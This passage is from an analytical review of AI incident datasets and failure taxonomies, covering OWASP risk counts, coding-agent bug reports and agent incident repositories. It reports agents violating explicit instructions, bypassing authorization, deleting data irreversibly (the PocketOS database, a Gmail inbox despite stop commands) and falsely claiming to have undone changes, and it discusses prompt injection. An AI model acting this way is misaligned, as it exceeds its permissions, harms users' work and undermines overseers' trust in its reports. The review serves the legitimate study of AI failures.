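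Wilson's own comments make that assumption harder to accept. He told ReversingLabs that injection is now widely regarded as unavoidable, and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. The two positions could both be right if defenses often fail to stop an injection but limit what the model can reach afterward, so that the attack succeeds without causing anything worth reporting.

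The defense effect could be tested with companies' internal logs. If it is real, well-defended companies should record many attempted injections but few that cause damage, and poorly defended companies with similar products should record more damage. Published incidents can't show this because they leave out failed attempts.

There are at least three other explanations, and more than one may be true.

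The first is that injections rarely receive a vulnerability number. Vulnerability databases are organized around flaws in particular products, and entries list the affected versions and often a fix. Prompt injection exploits a weakness common to language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. No vendor can release a version that removes this weakness, so a successful injection may never get an entry.

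A study of security advisories, which are public notices about software flaws, provides some evidence against this. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. They excluded 35 that affected unrelated software and randomly sampled 100 of the rest. Two researchers coded the sample using OWASP's 2025 list, giving each advisory as many labels as it needed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76.

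| Risk (2025 list) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Prompt injection was the third most common risk, so at least one public database contains a substantial number of injections. But the sample covers only open-source software. The operator of a commercial chatbot can often fix a problem without publishing anything, and may also have better defenses than a small open-source project. To estimate how many injections never get an entry, researchers could check how many vendor-confirmed attacks received one.

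OWASP's classifiers may also have labeled prompt injections by their consequences. In one advisory that Shifat and colleagues describe, an attacker's prompt influences the arguments the model sends to a tool, the software doesn't check them, and the tool executes them. The event begins as a prompt injection, but a coder could also reasonably label it improper output handling or excessive agency.

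Such chains are common in the sample. Of the 18 advisories labeled prompt injection, 10 were also labeled improper output handling and 10 excessive agency. Seven had both of these labels, so 13 had at least one. If each advisory were given only one label, for the consequence rather than the cause, at most five would remain under prompt injection.

If this happened in OWASP's data, it would also weaken the finding about excessive agency, because some of the incidents that appear to support its third place would be injections labeled as excessive agency. The reports on OWASP's method don't specify whether the classifiers could assign several labels, or how often their labels matched those of human coders. OWASP could settle the question by having people recode a random sample of the 6,639 incidents, with separate columns for cause and consequence.

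The mix of databases may matter even more. Vulnerability databases record flaws in software, while databases of AI harms record events that affected people, including many in which a system was simply wrong. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in their 100 advisories, and they suggest this may reflect what people report rather than an absence of the risk. Misinformation therefore probably ranks high in OWASP's data mostly because of the AI-harm database.

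If so, misinformation's position depends heavily on how many records OWASP took from each source. Suppose misinformation made up 40% of the AI-harm records and none of the vulnerability records. If a tenth of the 6,639 incidents came from the AI-harm database, misinformation would be 4% of the total. If half did, it would be 20%. That difference could move it from a minor category to one of the largest, without any change in how often models mislead people.

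Separate counts for each database would show how much the mix of databases matters. Researchers can already run a rough test without OWASP's data by using *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (emmanuelgjr, 2026), a public dataset that keeps the original source and the OWASP labels for each entry. They could rank the risks within each source and compare the orders. They would first need to remove entries that aren't events, since the dataset includes one for every attack type in a popular testing tool. The dataset also excludes harms that consist only of bias or unfairness, so it would still lean towards security.

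The published accounts give no firm basis for ranking these explanations, but the mix of databases and the labeling of consequences could each produce a large gap even if companies had no defenses against injection.

### What the list can show about agents

The list covers models used as components of an application. According to Mend.io, OWASP directs readers to the agentic Top 10 (ASI01 to ASI10) once a model can call tools, retain information between sessions and cause effects elsewhere.

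Excessive agency falls on both sides of that boundary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the entry, the damaging action can result from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, so no attacker is necessary. The deleted folder from the first section fits this description well, because the agent had permission to delete shared files without asking. But an assistant that deletes files is also an actor, so OWASP's rule would put the case on the agentic list, where it fits less well.

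The incident counts don't show how common each agentic category is, because the published results don't separate incidents involving agents from those involving chatbots or other applications, and the excessive agency category combines failures that the agentic list divides among several entries. The 2026 edition includes an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list. Someone could use it to convert the counts, but Li and colleagues' experience with mapping by name suggests that recoding the incidents one by one would be much more reliable.

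In the 2026 vote, security practitioners ranked misinformation low, although it was among the most frequently recorded problems. Misinformation often involves no attacker, and the specialists behind the agentic Top 10 may similarly be underrating agent problems of this kind. The evidence is limited to one category in one year of data, and that category's high incident count may depend heavily on OWASP's choice of databases.

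## Coding agents: 547 user-reported failures compared with 185 research papers

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sorted 547 complaints from the public issue trackers where developers of coding agents collect bug reports. The complaints came from programmers, who have little reason to think like attackers and who report problems such as an agent deleting their work. Al Hasan and Biswas compared the complaints with 185 research papers on models that write code and concluded that researchers had almost entirely missed the most common failures. The complaints are good evidence that these failures happen, but the comparison with research is weaker evidence than it appears.

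The study covers "operational safety", meaning unintended harm during ordinary use. It excludes attacks, so its counts can't show whether attacks or ordinary use do more damage.

### Selecting the papers and complaints

The paper search started with 68,816 papers from 22 conferences on software engineering, security, machine learning, language processing and ethics, covering January 2020 to December 2025. A list of mostly safety-related keywords cut these to 19,350, and a requirement for words such as "code", "program" or "agent" cut them to 2,302. Three language models then voted on whether each paper was mainly about code generation, which left 462. Manual review reduced these to 148 papers that described clear failures. Following citations to and from those papers produced 5,286 more candidates, of which only 37 were relevant, for a total of 185.

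To collect the complaints, Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems on GitHub. They dropped six agent frameworks, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, because most of their issues concerned the surrounding software rather than the model, such as bugs in the interface. The other 13 repositories had 16,586 issues. The same three language models selected 789 of them, and three reviewers confirmed 547. The reviewers rejected setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs that did no operational damage.

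Human reviewers confirmed 69% of the issues the models selected, but the study reports no check of the 15,797 that the models rejected. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their filter favours precision and may miss poorly documented failures. A long report with logs attached was probably much more likely to be selected than a one-line complaint about a missing folder.

### Thirty-three risk types

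The first author wrote an initial codebook from failures named in the papers, such as copyright violation and invented software packages. He then open-coded 118 issues, recording what the user wanted, what the agent did, how severe the failure was and what damage followed. Two more coders trained by labelling 100 issues together. On validation sets of 30 and 39 issues, their labels agreed with the first author's, with kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. The three then coded the remaining issues, added labels for failures that didn't fit the codebook, and merged related labels. For example, they merged "infinite loops" and "memory leaks" into "resource exhaustion".

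These kappas are very high, well above those of Li and colleagues' two human coders. This may be partly because the new coders had just practised on 100 issues and were scored against the first author's labels. The scores show that trained colleagues can reproduce one person's judgement, which is easier than applying written definitions without that training. Al Hasan and Biswas also don't explain how they calculated kappa for issues with several labels, or whether the scores cover severity.

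The final taxonomy has 33 risk types in seven dimensions: system safety, security and privacy, functional integrity, trust and transparency, maintainability, behavioral alignment, and legal and ethical risks. The main table has 29 rows, apparently because four rows each combine two related types. Thirteen rows include user-reported issues but no papers, and three include papers but no issues, so neither source alone would have produced the whole list.

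Al Hasan and Biswas describe the categories as mutually exclusive, but a single event often involves several. The category counts for the 547 issues add up to 999, or about 1.8 labels per issue. In one case, a developer working on a live system told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent violated this constraint by changing a configuration file, and the system failed to start. It then falsely reported that it had reversed the change, which is deception.

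### What users reported

| Failure | Issues (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 0 |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 0 |
| Deception | 86 | 0 |
| Secrets leakage | 44 | 13 |
| Package hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Constraint violations, in which the agent disregards an explicit instruction, appear in 40.4% of the issues. Destructive operations are irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorization. The folder deletion described in the first section is an example. In an authorization bypass, the agent gets around its permissions, for instance by editing files outside its permitted directory. Package hallucination means writing code that depends on a software library that doesn't exist.

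An earlier version of the paper defined "deception" as an agent that "verbally lies", which implies intent. The later version defines it as an unsupported claim to have done something. This definition is better for coding bug reports, because a report can show that a claim was false but not why the model made it.

Ten of the 13 papers on secrets leakage concern models that memorize their training data. Users mostly reported a different problem, in which an agent exposes passwords or keys while it works, and this problem is less studied than the total of 13 suggests. While debugging an authorization error, one agent searched the developer's machine for credentials and sent them to an outside service.

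The coders rated severity from 1 to 5. They put 60% of the 547 issues in the top two levels, rating 150 critical and 176 high. Critical failures cause immediate, irreversible harm, as when an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. High-severity failures are recoverable but need extensive manual repair. The coders recorded the damage separately from the failure, and found degraded systems in 411 issues, data loss in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial loss in 48.

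The 60% covers only the failures people report. The user who lost those 3,421 lines said it had compromised 23 days of work, and someone who loses that much is much more likely to file an issue than someone whose agent chose a clumsy variable name.

The study's account of causes is less convincing. Its most common contributing factor, "instruction prioritization failure" (244 issues), nearly restates that the agent violated an instruction. Some of the evidence is agents' own apologies, such as one agent's statement that it had been "taking shortcuts", but a model can produce a plausible confession without access to what caused its behavior. Al Hasan and Biswas also examined 15 issues and attributed nine to faults in the model and six to faults in the software around it. They treat this result as preliminary because public issues rarely include traces.

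Bug fixing and setup or configuration account for over 65% of the incidents, while documentation accounts for 46 issues and optimization for 18. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend tighter permissions for bug fixing and setup or configuration. But if programmers mostly use agents to fix bugs, most failures will occur during bug fixing even if every task is equally risky. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge in their limitations that they can't estimate risk per task, although elsewhere they write that catastrophic risk "scales directly with environmental autonomy".

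Severity within each task is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how often people use agents for that task. High or critical failures made up 65.1% of those in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup and configuration. More than half of the documentation and optimization failures were less severe. Some issues must count toward both bug fixing and setup, though, because the two tasks have 77 and 65 destructive operations, and the whole dataset has only 134.

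### How much research did the search miss?

The decisive filter in the paper search was the requirement that a study be mainly about code generation, since the keywords were broad enough to include most work on agent safety. A paper about agents that delete emails or misuse a file system would fail the language models' vote on this requirement, however closely its subject resembled the complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore compared what agents do on people's computers with research on the code that models write, so a shortage of papers on destructive operations is unsurprising.

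The search also left out journals, preprints and company reports, except those found through the citation search. Research on agents moves quickly and often appears first as preprints, so a conference search that ended in December 2025 lags behind current work.

Some of the zeros are also hard to trust. The paper counts in the main table add up to 60, but the corpus has 185 papers, so at least 125 papers have no label there. The row for insecure coding practices has 41 issues and no papers. Its example is code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. Yet Al Hasan and Biswas cite studies that found this kind of flaw in code written by language models, including one from a conference on their search list. They may have excluded those studies because their definition covers only code that an agent also executes, but a reader of the table would wrongly conclude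 that nobody had studied the problem.

Researchers who study agents had already named destructive actions. Nöther and colleagues' BAD-ACTS test (2025) includes removing files without permission, although an attacker causes the behavior there. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* covers harm that agents operating a computer cause without a malicious request. Its list of unintended behaviors includes permanently deleting a file, altering file permissions and sending unauthorized messages. The paper appeared in February 2026, too late for the search to find, but its subject would probably have excluded it anyway.

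There is good support for the narrower finding that, before 2026, researchers recognized destructive actions mostly as something an attacker makes an agent do, and paid much less attention to the same actions during ordinary programming. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines overeager behavior as actions the user never authorized, taken during a harmless task that the agent could have completed within its limits. It argues that no earlier benchmark measured this behavior, because existing safety tests relied on inputs crafted by an attacker.

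Later benchmarks have started to fill this gap. *V³AST-Bench* (October 2026) has a category called "Destructive Operations" and draws on issue reports from deployed agents, but every unsafe task still involves a direct or indirect attack. *VeriHarm-Bench* (November 2026) comes closer to the users' complaints because it counts deleting or overwriting unrelated files as unintended harm if the user didn't ask for it and a careful agent could have finished the task without it.

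### One product's users

All 19 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas cite come from the tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They don't give a count for each product, but they acknowledge that the incidents are concentrated in a few tools, such as Claude Code, and attribute this to the tools' popularity and busy issue trackers.

The list of repositories suggests that Claude Code accounts for a very large share of the reported failures. Most of the other 12 repositories hold models such as Code Llama and CodeBERT, which can't delete a file unless someone connects them to tools. Qwen Code, another command-line agent, is a clear exception. The six frameworks that Al Hasan and Biswas excluded would have added more agents, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were not on the list. The annotated dataset is public, so anyone could publish the breakdown and recalculate the main percentages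 without Claude Code.

The concentration matters because a product's design affects what its users can complain about. Claude Code reads users' instructions from a CLAUDE.md file, and one of the cited issues reports that the agent frequently violates them. Someone who has written down a rule can easily show that the agent broke it. Users of a tool that doesn't encourage written rules might describe the same behavior as a bad edit, and the people classifying the reports would then have less reason to label it a constraint violation.

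The frequencies also change quickly. Contextual forgetting, in which an agent loses track of the state of the work or of earlier constraints, made up 16 of the 99 labels from October 2025 but only 7 of the 179 from December. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer context windows, which can take in more text at once, may explain the decline, but they can't confirm this because many reports don't record the model's version. A ranking of failures from 2025 may therefore describe current agents poorly.

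Users can report only the failures they notice. In one case, an agent set up an enterprise-grade database on Microsoft's Azure cloud for 35 megabytes of data. The developer found out six months later, from a bill for $2,400. If the bill had been smaller, the developer might never have reported the failure to the tracker. Deception is especially likely to be undercounted, because a user who believes an agent's false report won't complain about it.

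A failure can be common even when few users report it. Package hallucination appears in one user-reported issue and six papers. In one of those papers, Spracklen and colleagues found over 205,000 distinct invented package names in 576,000 code samples from the models they tested. Users may see an installation error, ask the agent to fix it and carry on without reporting it. Al Hasan and Biswas instead treat the difference between the counts as a sign that researchers concentrate on the problems of older tools.

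Al Hasan and Biswas note that companies may also handle failures privately. People other than the user rarely appear on the tracker. In the deleted folder example, the worker might file an issue, but the eleven colleagues who lost their drafts may not know which agent was responsible.

### The AI Model Risk Catalog

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison earlier, for AI models in general rather than agents. It compared the risks that developers and researchers name with the incidents in the AIID.

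The study drew the developers' view from model cards, the documents that describe models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. In July 2024 there were 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section related to risks. Most of those sections contained only the default template, and 96% were exact duplicates of others. The language model GPT-4o extracted short statements of risk from the 2,672 cards with unique sections, and the team checked and consolidated them into a catalog of 2,863. The researchers' view came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The AIID supplied 869 incidents.

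Rao and colleagues compared all three sources using the repository's seven categories. GPT-4o classified each of the developers' risks and each incident three times, and the team kept a category if it appeared at least twice. The table below merges the bias and toxicity category with the technical failures and limitations category. The researchers' figure for the merged row is 100% minus the total for their other categories.

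| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxicity, technical failures and limitations | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. For malicious use, the gap between developers and incidents is too large to dismiss, but the gap between researchers and incidents is only five percentage points and may come partly from the labelling. People labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, and its most common error was labelling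 risks as malicious use when people had put them in other categories.

The developers' percentages are also an imperfect measure of what developers worry about. They come from 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates, so a warning copied from a popular model's card counts again each time somebody reuses it. The percentages therefore partly reflect which cards people copy.

Socioeconomic harm is much rarer among the incidents than among the risks the researchers identified. The news reports behind the AIID tend to miss slow harms, so Rao and colleagues reasonably decline to call the researchers wrong.

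The AIID and the GitHub trackers record very different events. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the AIID incidents, but the coding-agent taxonomy has no category for them, because a victim of a deepfake scam has no reason to post on a coding tool's tracker. News outlets seldom report a programmer's deleted files. If they did, the seven categories would hide most of what matters about the case, because it would probably count as a technical failure, along with a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

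## Twelve failure modes derived from 695 public incidents

Wang and colleagues studied 695 public incidents involving agents that ranged from smart speakers to shopping agents, whereas bug trackers cover one kind of agent and record its failures as programmers see them. They sorted the incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it, derived twelve failure modes, and tested whether the list was complete. The study gives good evidence that these failures recur in publicly reported incidents, but weaker evidence that the list is complete or will still be enough as agents work more independently.

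### The two repositories

The incidents come from the AIID and AIAAIC, both of which rely heavily on news reports. In the AIID, a "report" is one source document and an "incident" is the editors' short account of an event, so ten articles about the same deletion should produce one incident. The records are public allegations, and the editors don't determine whether every claim is true.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near harm qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. By the same rule, the database would probably leave out a bad deletion that an agent's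 own confirmation step prevented, so its records can't show how often such safeguards work.

AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, it also accepts legal and research documents, while the AIID relies on media reports.

### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

On June 17, 2026, AIAAIC held 2,249 records and the AIID held 1,505, a total of 3,754. Wang and colleagues searched them for 98 agent products, which they had selected from more than 400 product names in AIAAIC's records. They also took every record tagged "agentic" or with "agent" or "bot" in its title. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed 29 duplicates.

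They then read the news reports behind each candidate and applied three exclusion rules.

| Reason for exclusion | Records |
|---|---|
| The subject was not a deployed agent (for example, a marketing claim) | 135 |
| The agent caused no actual failure or harm | 52 |
| The failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it (for example, a dispute over training data) | 68 |

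That left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers screened the same 50 candidates separately, with a kappa of 0.85.

A failure can qualify as an incident without causing much damage, so the total of 695 is not a count of realized harm. In one incident, ChatGPT began addressing users by first names they had never given it. The definition of an agent is also broad, so the corpus includes Amazon's Alexa, Tesla's Autopilot and Apple's automatic news summaries.

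Wang and colleagues recorded how independently each system worked. In low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved each time the system contributed. In high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones, so limiting the word "agent" to systems that work largely on their own would exclude about two-thirds of the corpus.

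### From incidents to failure modes

Wang and colleagues took their main divisions from 18 guidelines for designing AI products that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019, before today's agents existed. The guidelines cover four stages: when a person first encounters the system, during interaction, when something goes wrong, and over time. Wang and colleagues merged the first stage into the second because questions about what an agent is and can do remain open while it works.

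The team derived the modes from the incidents in the three remaining stages. Two researchers open-coded a random sample of 200 incidents. The team then merged, split and redefined the groups, and the two researchers recoded the sample after each revision. This took more than sixteen rounds. The team split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions.

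| Stage | Failure mode | What people experience | Incidents | Low / high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | They don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 88 | 63 / 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 / 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 / 19 |
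| | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 45 / 36 |
| | Boundary violation | It goes beyond what they thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 / 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 152 | 114 / 38 |
| | No timely intervention | They can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 / 54 |
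| | Intervention or handoff failure | They try to stop the agent or bring in a person, and fail | 42 | 25 / 17 |
| | No effective repair | They can't undo the action, correct the result or obtain redress | 42 | 22 / 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | Its behavior moves away from its role or from what they want | 56 | 43 / 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission they gave for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 / 28 |
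| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | They come to rely on it for support, judgment or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 49 / 5 |

An incident can have several modes, and the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

The same two researchers tested the definitions by separately coding 139 incidents. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioral drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. These are high scores, but the coders had spent sixteen rounds developing the definitions together. Wang and colleagues also don't mention keeping the original 200 incidents out of the test. If they drew the 139 from the whole corpus, the coders would already have read about 40 of them many times.

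In the first section's terms, the twelve modes describe failures as people experience them. Several, including boundary violation, would fit the deleted-folder example. In a similar real case from the corpus, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. The researchers use that case to illustrate limited visibility, because the user couldn't see which files the agent was removing.

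Boundary violation is the most common failure mode. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. In another, a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Both systems went beyond the request, but a confirmation step before payment would prevent only the first failure. A developer would need a narrower category to choose a remedy.

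An incident counts as an intervention failure only if somebody tried to stop the agent. For example, a director of alignment at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox. The agent ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

The example for overextended authority fits its category less well. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The category's definition requires permissions that "gradually extend", but Kiro seems to have had too much access from the moment it received the task.

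### The PocketOS deletion

Wang and colleagues illustrate "no timely intervention" with the case of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the event to April 24, 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

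Writing for the hosting provider, Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered the whole Railway account, far more than the task required. A user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface too.

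This detail supports Wang and colleagues' main argument, that the outcome of a failure depends on how people set up the agent as well as on the model. If the delay had been in place, the agent could have made the same mistake in the same nine seconds, and someone could still have reversed it.

Accounts of the damage differ. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but confirmed the following Monday that the company had its data back, as Farrant reports. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway recovered all of it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". A coder relying on that summary would record lost data, while one who read the AIID's entry, which mentions the recovery, would record an outage.

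Wang and colleagues make a similar slip. Their discussion lists PocketOS's deleted backups among actions that destroyed the means of undoing them, but the AIID entry they cite describes Railway helping to recover the data. This doesn't affect their choice of failure mode, since nobody could have stopped the deletion in time, but it would matter to anyone counting irreversible harm.

### How complete is the list?

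Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the corpus. All 23 fitted existing modes, and the researchers concluded that the taxonomy was saturated even though the search was not exhaustive.

Their numbers allow a more precise answer. The estimates below are our own calculations and do not appear in the paper.

The 23 records are 8.2% of the sample. If the same share holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents and found 695 out of 923, or roughly 75%. Because the sample was small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 330, making the share found 68% to 82%. That share would be somewhat higher if some of the missed records duplicate incidents already in the corpus. This is a respectable result for a search that relied on product names, tags and two words in titles.

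The evidence for saturation is weaker. If a share *p* of the missed incidents needed a new mode, the chance that a random sample of 23 would include none of those incidents is (1 − *p*)^23, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%. So the test gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of the missed incidents (some 28 of the 228) need a new mode.

Eight of the twelve existing modes each appear in less than 12% of the corpus, so a test on 23 missed incidents can't rule out a thirteenth mode as common as most of them. If a new mode made up 5.5% of the missed incidents, the same share that the limited visibility mode has of the corpus, the sample would contain no example of it about 27% of the time.

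The researchers also judged for themselves whether incidents fit the categories, using broad definitions. Almost any unwanted action by an agent can count as a boundary violation, so a new kind of failure might fit an old category without anyone noticing it was new.

The researchers developed the modes from 200 incidents and could have run a much larger test on the remaining 495. If they had frozen the list and none of the 495 had needed a new mode, the upper bound on the share of incidents needing one would have been about 0.6%. They applied the finished codebook to the whole corpus, but they don't report whether coders could mark an incident as fitting none of the modes, or how often coders wanted to.

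### Estimating what neither repository recorded

The 75% describes how well the search covered the two repositories and doesn't account for incidents that neither recorded. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many incidents both missed.

Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title. They found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, with six in both. The AIID therefore had six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%. If it also had 30% of all such incidents, its 16 would imply a total of about 53:

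estimated total = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

Together, the two lists contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. This is again our calculation, and it is only an illustration because, with just six matches, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 30 to more than 70.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one makes it no more likely to be in the other. But a story that many newspapers cover is likely to reach both repositories, and a failure no journalist hears about will probably reach neither. If agents caused 200 incidents, 40 made the news, and each repository recorded a random half of those 40, each would have 20 incidents, with about ten in common. The formula would then give 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is the correct number of incidents in the news but misses the other 160.

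Other problems push the estimate up by reducing the overlap between the repositories. The repositories have different rules about what to include, and their editors choose different words. For example, AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion uses the term "AI coding assistant", so the case would not appear in AIAAIC's list of "agent" titles even if the AIID used "agent" in its own title.

The full set of candidates shows how unstable the method is. The researchers found only 29 duplicates among all 979 records, so the same formula gives a total of more than 7,000 incidents, nearly twice the number of records in both repositories combined. At the overlap rate of the "agent" titles, there would have been about 160 duplicates. Recent, prominent agent incidents may be more likely to reach both repositories than older chatbot stories, or the researchers may have missed some duplicates, in which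 case the corpus counts some events twice. Matching the 695 incidents by date and company would settle this.

### Does autonomy change only the form of a failure?

All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form each failure takes but doesn't require a new taxonomy. For example, a chatbot might make a false statement that the user can challenge, while an agent might already have made a mistaken change to someone's files.

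The point about form is convincing. The claim that the categories stay the same is harder to test with this corpus, because the researchers built the categories from incidents at both levels of autonomy and revised them until they covered both. About two-thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the categories stay the same partly because of this method, and that a corpus weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different ones.

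The claim that every category spans both low and high autonomy depends on where the category boundaries are drawn. The dependency mode's low-autonomy incidents include a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a companion chatbot. Its high-autonomy example is a Tesla driver who died in a crash after using Autopilot for months. The driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was engaged. Emotional attachment and inattentive supervision are different problems with different remedies. If they were separate modes, one would probably be almost entirely low-autonomy and the other almost entirely high-autonomy, and the claim would fail.

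Even with the existing categories, the mix changes a great deal. The percentages here are our calculations from the published counts.

| Failure mode | Share of low-autonomy incidents | Share of high-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 38% | 38% |
| Unclear provenance | 41% | 17% |
| No timely intervention | 1% | 22% |
| Unhealthy dependency | 11% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about frequency from these differences, since the corpus reflects what people reported. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so changes in products and in journalists' interests could explain part of the gap. Only six low-autonomy incidents are coded "no timely intervention", so labeling a few of them differently could leave the mode with hardly any low-autonomy cases. For example, one of the six is an Apple notification that announced the winner of a darts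 championship before the final was played, and a coder could just as well label it an undetected failure.

The study's scope also excluded some of the most likely sources of new categories, because it left out failures that happen entirely among agents unless the consequences reach people. Wang and colleagues found no incidents in which agents represented people with conflicting interests, which they consider the situation most likely to require a new mode. A better test would be to give the 242 high-autonomy incidents to researchers who haven't seen the twelve modes and compare the categories they produce.

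The broader claim, that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings, is plausible but untested here, because the incidents involve different models doing different tasks. Wang and colleagues propose the right experiment, which is to keep the model and task fixed and vary only the settings.

The paper also suggests that repositories record more about each incident, such as the agent's level of autonomy and whether anyone could undo the result. These additions would be useful. The paper lists who suffered the harm as missing too, but the AIID already has a field for that.

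### Earlier schemes based on incidents

Other researchers have used similar records to produce quite different categories. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms. It drew on more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents, but its first draft came from existing taxonomies, human rights charters and a survey of AIAAIC's users. The team then tested and revised the draft by annotating 39 incidents over nine rounds. Incidents therefore shaped the categories less than the figure of 1,500 suggests.

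Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They also started from published taxonomies, and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in four categories. The incidents added only one harm that their review of earlier work had missed, which was AI-generated content flooding places meant for human work. For example, some magazines had to close their submission pages because of AI-written stories.

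Their most common failure mode was malicious use, found in 198 of the 499 incidents. Many of these 198 involved deepfakes. Wang and colleagues used the same two repositories but have no such mode. They searched only for incidents involving agents and excluded harms that didn't arise in an interaction with an agent. The rules for including incidents shaped the categories at least as much as the repositories did.

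Only three of the 499 incidents involved AI-generated code. Coding agents were less common when Li, Bickersteth and colleagues did their work, but programmers' problems also seem to have rarely reached these repositories. Al Hasan and Biswas, by comparison, found 547 failures on GitHub. The harm counts also need some care, because the annotators assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

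Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out that both repositories define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC's definition also requires it to be "sudden". These definitions help explain why slow harms rarely appear in the repositories.

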